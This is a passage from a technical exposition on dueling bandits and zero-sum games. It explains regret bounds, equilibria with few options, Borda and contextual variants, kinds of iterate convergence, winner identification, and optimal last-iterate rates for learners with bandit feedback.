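The analysis of the algorithm also gives an upper bound. For some constant C, each copy's regret is at most C times the sum of √(x(t,i)/t) over the same rounds and options (with y in place of x for the column copy). Now use the fact that 2√(ab) is never more than a + b, with a = Δ(i)x(t,i)/2 and b = C²/(2Δ(i)t):

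C√(x(t,i)/t) ≤ Δ(i)x(t,i)/2 + C²/(2Δ(i)t).

Sum this over rounds, options and both copies. The first terms on the right add up to S/2. The second terms add up to at most C² × (1 + ln T) × the sum of 1/Δ(i), because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most 1 + ln T. So S is at most S/2 plus that amount, and hence at most twice that amount. The strong regret is half of S:

expected strong regret ≤ C² × (1 + ln T) × the sum over i ≠ c of 1/Δ(i).

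The upper bound on each copy's regret holds whichever option the copy is compared with, so R(T) also grows logarithmically. A copy can't play bad options too often, because its regret would then exceed the bound. In this special case, the copies' current strategies also converge to c.

The logarithmic bound is better than the √(KT) bound only if the margins Δ(i) are reasonably large. With ten options, margins of 0.2 and a million rounds, ln T times the sum of 1/Δ(i) is about 620, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT). With margins of 0.02 it is about 6,200, so the √(KT) bound is better. Both bounds hold at once, which is why the logarithmic bound is consistent with the worst-case limit of √T.

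Those figures leave out the constants, which are large. Ito and colleagues prove their bound with C = 19, so C² is 361, though they say a finer analysis would lower C. For ten options with margins of 0.2, the formula gives a regret bound of about 240,000 after a million rounds, but a learner that never played the winner would lose only 200,000. With C = 19, the theorem shows how regret grows in very long runs but puts almost no useful limit on it over the first million duels in this example.

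The logarithmic growth of regret can't be improved in general. Komiyama and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for dueling bandits in 2015, and Ito and colleagues have since extended it to games that are not symmetric. The chance that n duels mislead the learner about a margin Δ falls roughly like e^(−nΔ²). The learner needs about ln T/Δ² duels to reduce that chance to 1/T, which is small enough for a mistake not to matter over T rounds. Each duel adds about Δ to the regret, for a total of about ln T/Δ for every inferior option. The lower bound applies even if one program chooses both options with full knowledge of past duels, so it doesn't result from running two separate copies. Ito and colleagues show that the upper and lower bounds match for matrices in which every option has a score and each margin is the difference of two scores. For other matrices, a better choice of duels might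 reduce regret by a constant factor or more.

### Equilibria that use few options

When the top options form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, and the self-bounding argument no longer removes the √T term. But Balsubramani and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the von Neumann winner is unique and puts weight on only s of the K options, an algorithm can achieve regret of order √(sT), plus terms that depend on the preference matrix. Dudík and colleagues found s to be at most 5 in their search data. With s = 5 and K = 100, √(sT) is less than a quarter of √(KT).

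Ito and colleagues get a similar result from Tsallis-INF without assuming that the equilibrium is unique. Let s now be the largest number of options that any equilibrium strategy uses. For a preference matrix, their bound on each player's regret is of order

√(2(s − 1)T) + ω log T,

where ω adds up 1/Δ over the options outside that equilibrium, and Δ is how badly each of them scores against it. The first term is the price of continuing to balance the options that belong in the mixture, and the second is the price of finding out which ones don't. With a Condorcet winner s is 1, the first term vanishes and the logarithm remains.

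Copies of an option make this bound worse, even though the equilibrium is independent of clones. With three copies of option 1 in the three-option cycle, some equilibrium uses all five options, so s rises from 3 to 5 and the leading term grows by a factor of √2.

A second bound by Ito and colleagues depends on how uneven the equilibrium mixture is. It replaces the number of options with γ, the sum of the square roots of the equilibrium weights minus one. For an even three-way split γ is 0.73, for weights of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) it is 0.69, and for weights of 98%, 1% and 1% it is 0.19. If there are several equilibria, the bound uses the largest γ. The bound also includes a logarithmic term divided by a constant c. This term can be large, because c is small when strategies far from equilibrium have a small duality gap. Ito and colleagues construct a two-by-two game where γ shrinks as T grows and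 the whole bound is of order T^(1/3), which is below √T. However, that game is not a preference matrix. A preference matrix with only two options always has an equilibrium in which both players choose a single option.

### Weak regret can stop growing

Under weak regret, unlike strong regret, a learner that has found the Condorcet winner can keep it on one side of every duel and test challengers on the other without adding regret. It can keep testing indefinitely, and its total weak regret can still stay finite.

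Wang and Ding (2026) prove this with an algorithm built from simple tests. To compare two options, the learner repeats their duel until the share of wins differs from one half by more than a margin of error, which narrows as results come in. With a 5% error allowance and an option that wins 60% of the time, this takes about 860 duels. The learner starts with an arbitrary champion and divides the other options into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It runs a knockout tournament in each block, and the winner challenges the champion.

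The Condorcet winner becomes the champion as long as every test that involves it is correct. The other options may form cycles among themselves, and it doesn't matter which of them advance. Larger blocks get a larger share of the error allowance, which keeps the total number of duels proportional to the number of options K. The learner then repeatedly tests the champion against every challenger, using stricter tests each time, and replaces it if it appears to lose.

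Wang and Ding count one unit of regret for every round in which neither option is the Condorcet winner. If every option's probability of beating each other option differs from 1/2 by at least δ (half the margin in P), their bound on the expected total regret is of order K × ln(1/δ)/δ² and does not depend on T. An earlier method by Chen and Frazier, which keeps the winner of each duel for the next, had a bound of order K² under the same assumption.

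For strong regret, the same search gives a bound of order K log T when the margins are fixed. The learner has to stop exploring eventually and play the champion against itself, which adds no regret but gives no information. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain how to set the allowed probability of error. If the learner picks the wrong champion with probability 1/T, playing it for up to T rounds adds at most about one point of expected regret. But that level of certainty takes a number of duels proportional to log T, and the learner has to know T in advance. Wang and Ding avoid the need to know T by repeating the search at intervals.

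Neither version of the result applies when the top options in a preference matrix form a cycle, because weak regret is measured against a single best option.

### Aiming for the Borda winner costs more

All the bounds so far measure a learner against options that would have beaten its choices. If the goal is the Borda winner, regret instead measures how far the two chosen options' average results against a random opponent fall below the best average, and this changes the rate. If the preferences may also change from round to round, in a way an adversary fixed beforehand, the best possible regret is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) proves this with upper and lower bounds for a more general problem. For ten options and a million rounds, K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) is about 21,500, while √(KT) is about 3,200.

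The bounds differ because the learner has to keep testing good options against bad ones to estimate Borda scores, and playing the bad ones adds regret. In the three-option cycle, duels between options 1 and 2 would never reveal the large win over option 3 that makes option 2 the Borda winner. Changing preferences don't explain the difference, because sparring keeps its √(KT) bound when an adversary picks the matrices.

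A rough calculation gives the exponent. Let the learner use a fraction ρ of its rounds for duels between two options drawn uniformly at random. These rounds contribute at most ρT to the regret. The fewer there are, the noisier the estimates of the Borda scores, and this noise adds regret of order √(KT/ρ). The two terms are equal when ρ = (K/T)^(1/3), and each is then K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off in the worst case.

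A fixed preference matrix is easier to learn from than one an adversary changes. *Best-of-Three-Worlds Analysis for Dueling Bandits with Borda Winner* (Hu, Zhang and Kong, 2026) gives one algorithm that works in three settings without advance information about which one applies. If an adversary changes the preferences, its regret is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithms. If the matrix is fixed and the best Borda score leads by at least Δ, the order is K × log²T/Δ². If the matrix is fixed but some results are tampered with, the bound rises gradually with the amount of tampering. Earlier algorithms that adapted in this way assumed a Condorcet winner.

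Even in the fixed case, halving the lead Δ quadruples the bound because Δ is squared, whereas halving all the margins only doubles the bound for finding a Condorcet winner.

### When the best option depends on the context

In some applications, the learner sees a context x(t), such as a search query or a chatbot prompt, before it picks the two options in round t. For this setting, Dudík and colleagues use *policy regret*, which replaces the fixed option k in the definition of R(T) with a policy π. The comparison in round t is then with π(x(t)), the option that π recommends for that context, and the maximum is over all policies in a given set.

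One could treat every policy as a separate option, but sets of policies are huge. Thirty yes-or-no settings already make about a billion policies, and a bound of order √(1,000,000,000 × T) is worthless. Dudík and colleagues use sparring with two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that takes advice from policies. A duel then provides evidence about every policy that recommended one of the options in it, and with N policies the regret is of order

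√(K × T × ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a billion policies ln N is only about 21. The bound assumes nothing about how preferences depend on the context. But each copy has to store and update a weight for every policy in every round, so a billion policies are out of reach for practical purposes even though the regret bound is fine.

To avoid the list of weights, Dudík and colleagues designed two algorithms that rely on an *oracle*, a subroutine that finds the policy with the lowest total loss on a given list of contexts and losses. Ordinary programs for training classifiers do approximately this. The learner first plays m rounds of random duels, uses the oracle to compute an approximate von Neumann winner over policies, and plays it for the remaining rounds. The approximation error is of order K√(ln(N/δ)/m). Exploration adds up to m to the regret, and the approximation error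 adds up to T times its size in one round. Balancing the two gives regret of order (KT)^(2/3) × ln(N/δ)^(1/3). The T^(2/3) rate, which earlier came from the learner's goal, comes here from keeping the computation feasible.

That left a choice between low regret and a practical running time. In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) obtained both by assuming *realizability*, which means that the learner has a class of functions from contexts to preference matrices and the true function is in that class. The oracle is now a regression program that predicts the results of duels and learns from each one. Let E(T) be its own regret, the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class.

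The algorithm, MinMaxDB, runs as follows in each round:

1. The learner reads the context, and the regression program predicts the whole preference matrix, Y.
2. The learner looks for a mixed strategy p such that, for every option i, the predicted score of i against p plus 2/(γ × p(i)) is at most 5K/γ. The number γ sets the balance between exploring and exploiting.
3. It draws both options independently from p and runs the duel.
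4. It passes the result to the regression program.

If the predictions are right, the condition in step 2 prevents any option from beating p by much. It also allows p(i) to be small only if option i is predicted to lose clearly, because a small p(i) makes 2/(γ × p(i)) large. The learner therefore keeps collecting evidence on options that might be better than predicted.

A suitable p always exists, and the proof again uses skew-symmetry. If an opponent announced a mixed strategy first, the learner could copy it, with a little uniform exploration mixed in, and the predicted score would be close to zero. By the minimax theorem, the learner can guarantee the same score when it goes first.

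With such a p, the regret in one round is at most γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error, plus 5K/γ. Over T rounds this comes to (γ/4) × E(T) + 5KT/γ. The best choice of γ makes the two terms equal, and the regret is at most

√(5 × K × T × E(T)).

The size of E(T) depends on the function class. With M candidate functions, E(T) is of order ln M and the regret is of order √(KT ln M). If the preferences are a linear function of d features, the regret is of order √(dKT), up to a logarithm. Without context, the bound is √(K³T), which is K times the bound for sparring, because the regression program has to estimate roughly K² matrix entries, while sparring doesn't estimate the matrix.

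These bounds hold even for the stricter best-response regret, which compares the learner's strategy with the best reply to it in each round. But they depend on realizability, and a user population's preferences may not fit any function in the class. Saha and Krishnamurthy left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret without realizability. Known techniques for ordinary contextual bandits estimate every policy's regret as they run, and in duels, collecting the data for those estimates can cause high regret.

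The regression program must also meet the demanding requirement of predicting well in every round, whatever sequence of duels comes up. An *offline* regression program only has to fit a batch of independent examples. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), which is about ordinary contextual bandits, calls this the milder assumption because statistical theory offers more guarantees for offline regression and the programs are simpler. Saha and Schapire's *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits* applied offline regression to duels and proved a best-response regret bound of order K√T, up to logarithms, that also includes the regression error. This bound grows faster with the number of options than √(KT ln M) does. For a continuous range of options, where K would be infinite, Saha and Schapire's *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling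 Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2025) replaces K with a dimension d and gets order √(dT).

Contexts can also depend on earlier duels, as when the pair of items on a recommendation page influences what the user looks for next. Tsuchiya and colleagues analyse this case for Borda scores. If a visit has H steps and the learner knows how each pair affects the next step, the best possible regret is H^(1/3) times what it would be without this effect. For visits of ten steps, that is a little more than double. Regret is higher because the duels that reveal the Borda winner can also leave the user in a worse situation for the rest of the visit.

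## What low regret does and does not say about the strategy in use

A regret bound covers a whole run of duels, and the learner may play a different strategy in every round. Someone who wants to use the result needs a single strategy. Low regret guarantees that the average of the strategies played is good, but the learner's current strategy can still be terrible.

### Why the average strategy is good

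Let x(t) and y(t) be the mixed strategies of the row and column players in round t. A player's *average iterate* after T rounds is the mean of the strategies that player has used. The row player's is x̄ = [x(1) + … + x(T)]/T, and the column player's, ȳ, is defined in the same way.

Over T rounds the row player expects to earn the sum of x(t)ᵀPy(t). A fixed option k would have earned the sum of (Py(t))ₖ, which is T × (Pȳ)ₖ. The row player's regret is therefore

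T × maxₖ (Pȳ)ₖ − the sum of x(t)ᵀPy(t).

The column player earns the negative of the row player's payoff, and by skew-symmetry option k would have earned it T × (Px̄)ₖ. Its regret is

T × maxₖ (Px̄)ₖ + the sum of x(t)ᵀPy(t).

Add the two regrets and the payoffs cancel. What remains is T times the duality gap of the averages, so

Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (row player's regret + column player's regret) / T.

Ito and colleagues state this identity for zero-sum games in general. If both regrets grow like √T, the gap of the average iterate shrinks like 1/√T.

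After T duels, dividing the number of times each option appeared on either side by 2T gives a mixed strategy f. The learner's regret R(T) is exactly T × maxₖ (Pf)ₖ, so the gap of f is 2R(T)/T.

Keeping such a count is easy when the options fit in a table. Hait and colleagues note that averaging is cumbersome for neural networks, because a network with the average of two networks' weights doesn't generally behave like a mixture of the two. Another option is to save every version and pick one at random for each query, but that takes a lot of storage.

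### No regret, and a bad strategy in every round

In rock-paper-scissors, each option always beats one rival and always loses to the other. A learner could play rock against rock, then paper against paper, then scissors against scissors, and repeat this forever.

Over one full cycle, any fixed option would have won once, lost once and tied once. The learner's regret is therefore zero after every cycle, and in between it never exceeds 1. The average strategy plays each option one third of the time, which is the equilibrium. But in the first round of each cycle both players choose rock, so either could win with certainty by switching to paper. The duality gap in that round is 1 + 1 = 2, the largest possible value, and it is the same in every other round.

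This learner learns nothing, since a duel between two copies of an option gives no information. Its regret is low only because its mistakes cancel out. Real learning algorithms can behave similarly, though, and some gradient methods circle an equilibrium without approaching it.

### Four kinds of convergence

Hait and colleagues distinguish four things that "converging to equilibrium" can mean:

- *Average-iterate convergence*: the gap of the average strategies, Gap(x̄, ȳ), goes to zero.
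- *Random-iterate convergence*: the mean of the gaps in all rounds so far goes to zero. A strategy from a randomly chosen past round then probably has a small gap.
- *Best-iterate convergence*: the smallest gap in any round so far goes to zero.
- *Last-iterate convergence*: the gap of the current strategies, Gap(x(t), y(t)), goes to zero.

Last-iterate convergence is the strongest. If the gaps go to zero, so does their mean, which gives random-iterate convergence. Random-iterate convergence implies best-iterate convergence, because the smallest gap can't exceed the mean. It also implies average-iterate convergence, because the best single reply to a mixture of strategies does no better than separate best replies to each, so the average strategy's gap is at most the mean gap.

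None of these implications works in reverse, and neither best-iterate nor average-iterate convergence implies the other. Three ways of playing rock-paper-scissors show this.

| What both players do | Average | Random | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate through rock, paper and scissors | yes | no | no | no |
| Play the equilibrium once, then always rock | no | no | yes | no |
| Play rock in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the equilibrium otherwise | yes | yes | yes | no |

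In the last row, only 20 of the first million rounds are bad, so the mean gap is 0.00004, but bad rounds never stop occurring.

Best-iterate convergence helps little unless the learner can tell which round was best. To measure a strategy's gap, the learner has to test the strategy against its best replies, and Hait and colleagues point out that those replies can be bad strategies.

Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove random-iterate convergence for a simple method. The learner first tries every pair of options once. In each later round it draws a random payoff matrix. Each entry is centred on the average result for that pair, with a spread that narrows as results come in. The learner plays an equilibrium of the drawn matrix and updates the one entry it observed. If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the expected sum of the gaps over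 T rounds is of order √T.

Regret grows only as log T if both players use a single option in equilibrium. Small errors in the matrix then don't matter, because the sampled matrix usually has the same equilibrium as the true one. When the equilibrium is a mixture, even a small error shifts the weights and creates a small gap.

Abe and colleagues also find the exact constant in front of √T. For an even mixture of three options and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the constant is about 8.3, so the gaps over a million rounds add up to roughly 8,300, an average of 0.0083 per round. That total could still include 80,000 rounds with a gap of 0.1, possibly all at the end. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise, but a duel produces only a win or a loss.

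### Best-response regret

The sum of the gaps is a kind of regret. In each round, it compares the row player with the best reply to y(t) and the column player with the best reply to x(t), and these replies can be different options.

*Best-response regret*, which Saha and Krishnamurthy introduced for dueling bandits, uses one reply for both players. Imagine a challenger who knows P and both strategies, but not which options the players will draw. The challenger picks the option with the best average score against the two, and the round adds that score to the regret:

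maxₖ [(Px)ₖ + (Py)ₖ] / 2.

Let z = (x + y)/2 be the mean of the two strategies. The best-response regret of a round is then maxₖ (Pz)ₖ, which is half the duality gap when both players use z.

This measure detects the rotating learner, which adds 1 to it in every round. Averaged over the learner's draws, the measure is never smaller than the regret against a fixed option, because the challenger can choose a new option in each round.

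Regret can still be zero when both strategies are easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, with weights in the order rock, paper, scissors, this happens when the row player uses x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the column player uses y = (0, 1/3, 2/3).

| Strategy | Score of rock against it | Score of paper | Score of scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| y = (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
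| z = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean strategy z is the equilibrium, so the best-response regret is zero. But paper scores 2/3 against x, and rock and scissors each score 1/3 against y, so Gap(x, y) is 1. The row and column players' weaknesses cancel out within a single round, much as the rotating learner's mistakes cancel out over three rounds.

Whether this matters depends on which strategy people use. If every user sees one option from x and one from y, then z describes what users see. If an engineer deploys x alone, paper beats it 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Deploying z avoids this problem, as does drawing both options from the same strategy during learning, which is how Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm MinMaxDB works. When both options come from the same strategy, x, y and z are identical, and the best-response regret is exactly half the sum of the duality gaps.

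The challenger must not see the learner's draws. Two copies of rock always lose to paper, and paper averages 1/2 against a draw of rock and paper. By symmetry, the challenger can average at least 1/2 against every pair, so a challenger who could see the pair would cause any learner a regret of at least T/2. Saha and Krishnamurthy use an example like this to explain why the learner has to randomise and why the definition averages over its draws.

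One way to keep best-response regret low is *optimism*, treating uncertain options as better than the evidence suggests. Saha and Krishnamurthy adapt an optimistic method from research on multi-step games. The learner adds a bonus of about 1/√n to its estimate of each entry, where n is the number of duels so far between that pair of options. Both P(a,b) and P(b,a) get the bonus, so the estimates are optimistic for both players. The learner then draws a pair from a joint distribution under which, according to the raised estimates, neither player could expect to gain by committing to a fixed option.

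The two raised entries for a pair add up to twice the bonus, whereas the true entries add up to zero, so the best-response regret of a round is at most the expected bonus of the pair drawn. Each duel shrinks the bonus for its pair. If T duels are spread evenly over K² pairs, the bonuses add up to about K² × 2√(T/K²) = 2K√T. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove a bound of order K√T, up to logarithms.

### A good strategy in every round gives low regret

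Suppose a learner guarantees that Gap(x(t), y(t)) is at most C/√t in every round. Against any fixed option k, its expected regret in round t is [(Px(t))ₖ + (Py(t))ₖ]/2, which is at most half the gap. Over T rounds the total is at most

(C/2) × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T).

Since √t − √(t−1) = 1/(√t + √(t−1)) ≥ 1/(2√t), each term 1/√t is at most 2(√t − √(t−1)). The sum of these bounds telescopes to 2√T, so the regret is at most C√T.

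This regret is averaged over the learner's random draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret in a single run exceeds this average by at most a term of order √(T × ln(K/δ)).

If the guaranteed bound on the gap in each round shrinks more slowly, the resulting regret bound is weaker. If the gap is at most C/t^(1/4), the same calculation gives a regret bound of about (2/3) × C × T^(3/4). With C = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 21,000 instead of 1,000.

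Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study the same relationship for ordinary bandits in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where patients should get better treatments as evidence accumulates. An algorithm has a *uniform last-iterate guarantee* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of the option it plays stays below a bound in all rounds t simultaneously. The bound must shrink as a power of 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee better than order 1/√t on every problem, so a guarantee that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors is near-optimal.

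Liu and colleagues prove that a near-optimal guarantee implies near-optimal regret, of order √T up to logarithms, with the same probability 1 − δ. They note that this result does not cover expected regret. An algorithm that permanently discards options may, with probability up to δ, discard the best one and lose a fixed amount in every round from then on. Even a small chance of this loss, if it is fixed, makes expected regret grow in proportion to T.

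### Why optimistic algorithms keep making bad choices

Low regret doesn't imply a uniform last-iterate guarantee. The standard counterexamples are algorithms of the UCB type, short for "upper confidence bound". They play the option with the highest sum of its average reward and a bonus. A common bonus is

√(ln(2t²/δ) / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the option. While an option goes unplayed, n stays the same and t keeps growing, so its bonus slowly rises until the algorithm has to try it again. This happens infinitely often, even if the option is clearly bad.

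Suppose one of two options is worse by 0.1. The algorithm returns to the worse option roughly whenever that option's bonus exceeds 0.1, so it will have played it about ln(2t²/δ)/0.01 times by round t. Around round one million, it still plays it about once every 5,000 rounds. The total regret from these choices grows only logarithmically, but each one still adds 0.1, so no bound on a single round's regret that shrinks towards zero can hold in every round.

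A more refined version, lil'UCB, removes t from the bonus and makes only finitely many bad choices. Liu and colleagues show that it still lacks a near-optimal uniform guarantee. If two options differ by a small Δ, lil'UCB can still play the worse one around round 1/Δ⁴. Methods that eliminate options once the evidence against them is strong enough would have dropped it after about 1/Δ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. When Δ is 0.1, these are on the order of 10,000 and 100 rounds. Yet the cumulative performance of lil'UCB is near-optimal, which proves that good totals don't guarantee a good choice in each round. It remains unclear whether lil'UCB has a weaker uniform guarantee.

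These proofs are about ordinary bandits, which are zero-sum games where one player has a single option, so optimism also fails for zero-sum games as a class. In a preference matrix both players have the same K options, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Duels probably have the same problem, since a bonus that grows with time would send the learner back to bad options there too. Elimination is also hard to carry over to duels, because the best strategy in a cycle is a mixture, and a discarded option may be the only one that beats another option.

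### Finding the winner and stopping

Regret and last-iterate guarantees are meant for settings where people experience the options during learning. A company that tests chatbots with paid raters may not care how bad the answers are during the test. It wants to find the best chatbot in as few duels as possible, with a small probability of error δ. This problem is called *identification*, and every duel counts the same in it, whichever options are compared.

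Low regret can help identify the best option. Suppose a Condorcet winner c beats every other option by at least Δ. If other options fill at least half of the places in T duels, the strong regret is at least ΔT/2. So once the regret is below ΔT/2, c must be the most frequently played option. Identifying c doesn't guarantee low regret, because a method built for identification can run any number of duels between bad options.

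Relying on regret can waste many duels, however. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, designed a method specifically for identification. It repeatedly looks for an opponent that many of the remaining options do badly against, tests all of them against it and discards the worse half. For a preference matrix, the number of duels is of order

log(1/δ) × the sum over i ≠ c of 1/P(c,i)²,

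up to logarithmic factors. The best bound they could derive from earlier regret results replaces the sum by 1/Δ times the sum of 1/P(c,i), where Δ is the smallest margin. Take a thousand options of which the winner beats one by 0.01 and the rest with certainty. The regret route gives about 110,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, and the direct method about 11,000.

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that the bound of Maiti and colleagues, which they considered optimal up to logarithms, can be far too high. The bound is optimal when the winner c is every other option's toughest opponent. In other cases the learner can need fewer comparisons, because it can rule out option i by finding any option that beats it, not necessarily c.

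The shortcut requires duels both to find an opponent that beats option i and to confirm that it does. If s of the K options beat i by at least m, finding one of them takes on the order of K/(s × m²) duels, and confirming the result takes another log(1/δ)/m². Searching only for a very strong opponent reduces the number of duels needed for confirmation but increases the number needed for the search. The method of Saad and colleagues finds the best balance without advance information about the matrix, and they prove a lower bound that matches its performance up to logarithmic factors.

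Searching for strong opponents can take far fewer duels than testing everything against the winner. Suppose the winner beats each of 99 other options by only 0.02, but each of those loses to 12 of the others by 0.5. With δ = 5%, and again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, testing everything against the winner takes about 740,000 duels, while searching for strong opponents takes about 4,600. Almost all of the duels in that search are between two inferior options, so they would add to a learner's regret.

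If there is no Condorcet winner, the learner has to find a mixture, and finite noisy data can't determine its weights exactly. A reasonable goal is then a strategy with a gap of at most ε. The average-iterate identity implies that about K/ε² duels are enough for any matrix if regret is of order √(KT). It is harder to determine how many duels a particular matrix requires, and some should require far fewer than others.

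Theorists know the optimal number of samples only for small games. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) derives bounds for games in which one player has two options. These bounds don't cover any preference matrix with a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three options for each player. In *Open Problem*, Maiti (2025) asked for the optimal number of samples in games of any size.

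Jiang and Zhang (2026) made partial progress in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*. Their algorithm estimates the matrix, removes options one at a time as long as this barely changes the value of the estimated game, and then computes the weights of the remaining options. For games of any size, the number of samples grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², times constants that depend on the matrix and can be large.

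However, their ε has a weaker meaning because it limits only the *bias* of the estimated strategy, which is how far the average estimate over many runs is from an equilibrium. An algorithm that returned "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with equal probability would have no bias, yet each of its answers would have a duality gap of 2. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that getting a small gap with high probability would take several runs of their algorithm, so Maiti's question is still open for that stronger goal.

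## Proved rates for the strategy in use

The rate at which a last-iterate bound can shrink depends on what the players see. If each player sees only its own options and results, no high-probability bound can shrink faster than t^(−1/4). If each player also sees which option the opponent played, as the learner in a dueling bandit always does, the gap can shrink like t^(−1/2), which is also the rate for the average strategy. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at t^(−1/4) and 10,000 rounds at t^(−1/2).

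A guarantee for the strategy in use has little value unless it holds in every round. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a guarantee for a single round T, fixed in advance, is trivial to get, because the players can run any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then switch to the average of their past strategies.

### Players who can't see each other's choices

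In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved the limit for players who see only their own results. They used a game in which each player has two options. The table gives the row player's chance of winning.

| | Column option 1 | Column option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row option 1** | 1/3 + ε | 2/3 − ε |
| **Row option 2** | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The number ε lies between −1/12 and 1/12. Whatever its value, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each option half the time, and both of the row player's options then win exactly half the time. The row player's equilibrium strategy depends on ε, playing option 1 about 59% of the time if ε is 0.05 and about 43% of the time if ε is −0.05. The row player therefore has to find out the sign of ε. If ε is positive and the row player plays option 1 half the time or less, the column player has a reply that wins by a margin of at least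 ε.

The row player's only evidence about ε is how often option 1 wins, and this depends on what the column player is doing.

| Column player's weight on option 1 | Row option 1 wins if ε = 0.05 | Row option 1 wins if ε = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| 60% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| 51% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two cases become indistinguishable as the column player approaches equilibrium. If the column player's weight on option 1 is 1/2 + h, the win rates in the last two columns differ by 4hε. Reducing this weight from 60% to 51% divides the difference by ten, so the row player's test takes 100 times as long.

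The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose the gap has to stay below t^(−a) in every round, for some a below 1/2. The imbalance h can be at most of order t^(−a), because the row player could exploit a larger one. Each round provides evidence about ε of order h²ε², so the total over T rounds is of order ε² × T^(1−2a). The row player can tell the sign of ε only once this total is around 1, so it can't tell the sign of any ε smaller than about T^(−(1/2−a)). The gap is then about ε, which has to be within T^(−a). That requires 1/2 − a to be at least a, so a can't exceed 1/4.

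If only the expected gap has to be small, the column player can do better by concentrating its deviations in a few rounds. Around round t, it can play option 1 with certainty in a random fraction t^(−1/3) of the rounds and its equilibrium strategy in the others. Its contribution to the expected gap is then of order t^(−1/3). By round T, this produces about T^(2/3) informative rounds, enough to detect an ε of order T^(−1/3). Rare large deviations work better because the evidence grows with the square of h, while the contribution to the expected gap grows only in proportion to h.

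Fiegel and colleagues prove that t^(−1/3) is the best possible rate for the expected gap and t^(−1/4) the best for its root mean square. Hait and colleagues describe the same two rates as optimal, the first in expectation and the second with high probability. On the scale used here, the proved lower bound on the root mean square is t^(−1/4)/118, which exceeds 1/√t only after about 190 million rounds.

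### How algorithms reached the limit

At first, the best algorithms were far from these rates. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics…*, trace the first results for such players to Cai and co-authors (2023), who used mirror descent, which moves a strategy towards better options each round while penalizing large changes. The gap shrank like t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) in expectation.

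In 2025 Cai and colleagues improved the high-probability rate to t^(−1/5) by having each player run a low-regret algorithm in the background and play the running average of the strategies it produces. To continue, the background algorithm needs the score each option would have had against the opponent's latest background strategy, which the opponent never played on its own. Because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover these scores by taking t times the scores against the average of the first t strategies and subtracting t − 1 times the scores against the average of the first t − 1.

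This works well if the players see the expected score of every option. If they see only single noisy results, multiplying by t also multiplies the errors by t, so they have to repeat the t-th average strategy for about K × t⁴ rounds to estimate its scores well enough. After n such steps, they have played about K × n⁵/5 rounds and the gap is of order 1/n, which is of order (K/T)^(1/5) in terms of the total number of rounds T.

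*The Harder Path* contains a simpler method that reaches the optimal rate in expectation. In round t, both players explore with probability t^(−1/3) by taking one step of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Otherwise, they play that algorithm's average strategies. Around round one million, they explore in 1% of rounds. By then they have explored about 15,000 times, so the gap of the average strategies is of order 1/√15,000, or about 0.008. This is close to the loss per round from exploring, which is of order 0.01.

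The drawback is that the players have to explore in the same rounds. They do this by sharing a random number at the start, but separate players may not be able to coordinate this way. A second algorithm in the paper needs neither the shared number nor the averages, but it requires fixing the number of rounds in advance, and the full rate holds only near the end.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. With high probability, its algorithm keeps the gap within order t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in all rounds at once. The algorithm is a form of mirror descent with a different penalty, the *log-barrier*, which is the sum of −ln x(i) over all options. It grows without limit as any option's probability x(i) approaches zero.

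The log-barrier limits how much a single result can change the strategy. The player usually estimates losses by dividing each result by x(i), the probability of choosing option i, so a result for an option with a probability of 0.1% is multiplied by 1,000. With other penalties, one such result can change the strategy drastically. With the log-barrier, a step in x(i) is proportional to x(i)² times the estimated loss, which is at most 1/x(i). A single result therefore changes x(i) by at most a small fixed percentage, before the player rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

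Fiegel and colleagues did not calculate the constants, which they expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice. The table compares the methods, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of options.

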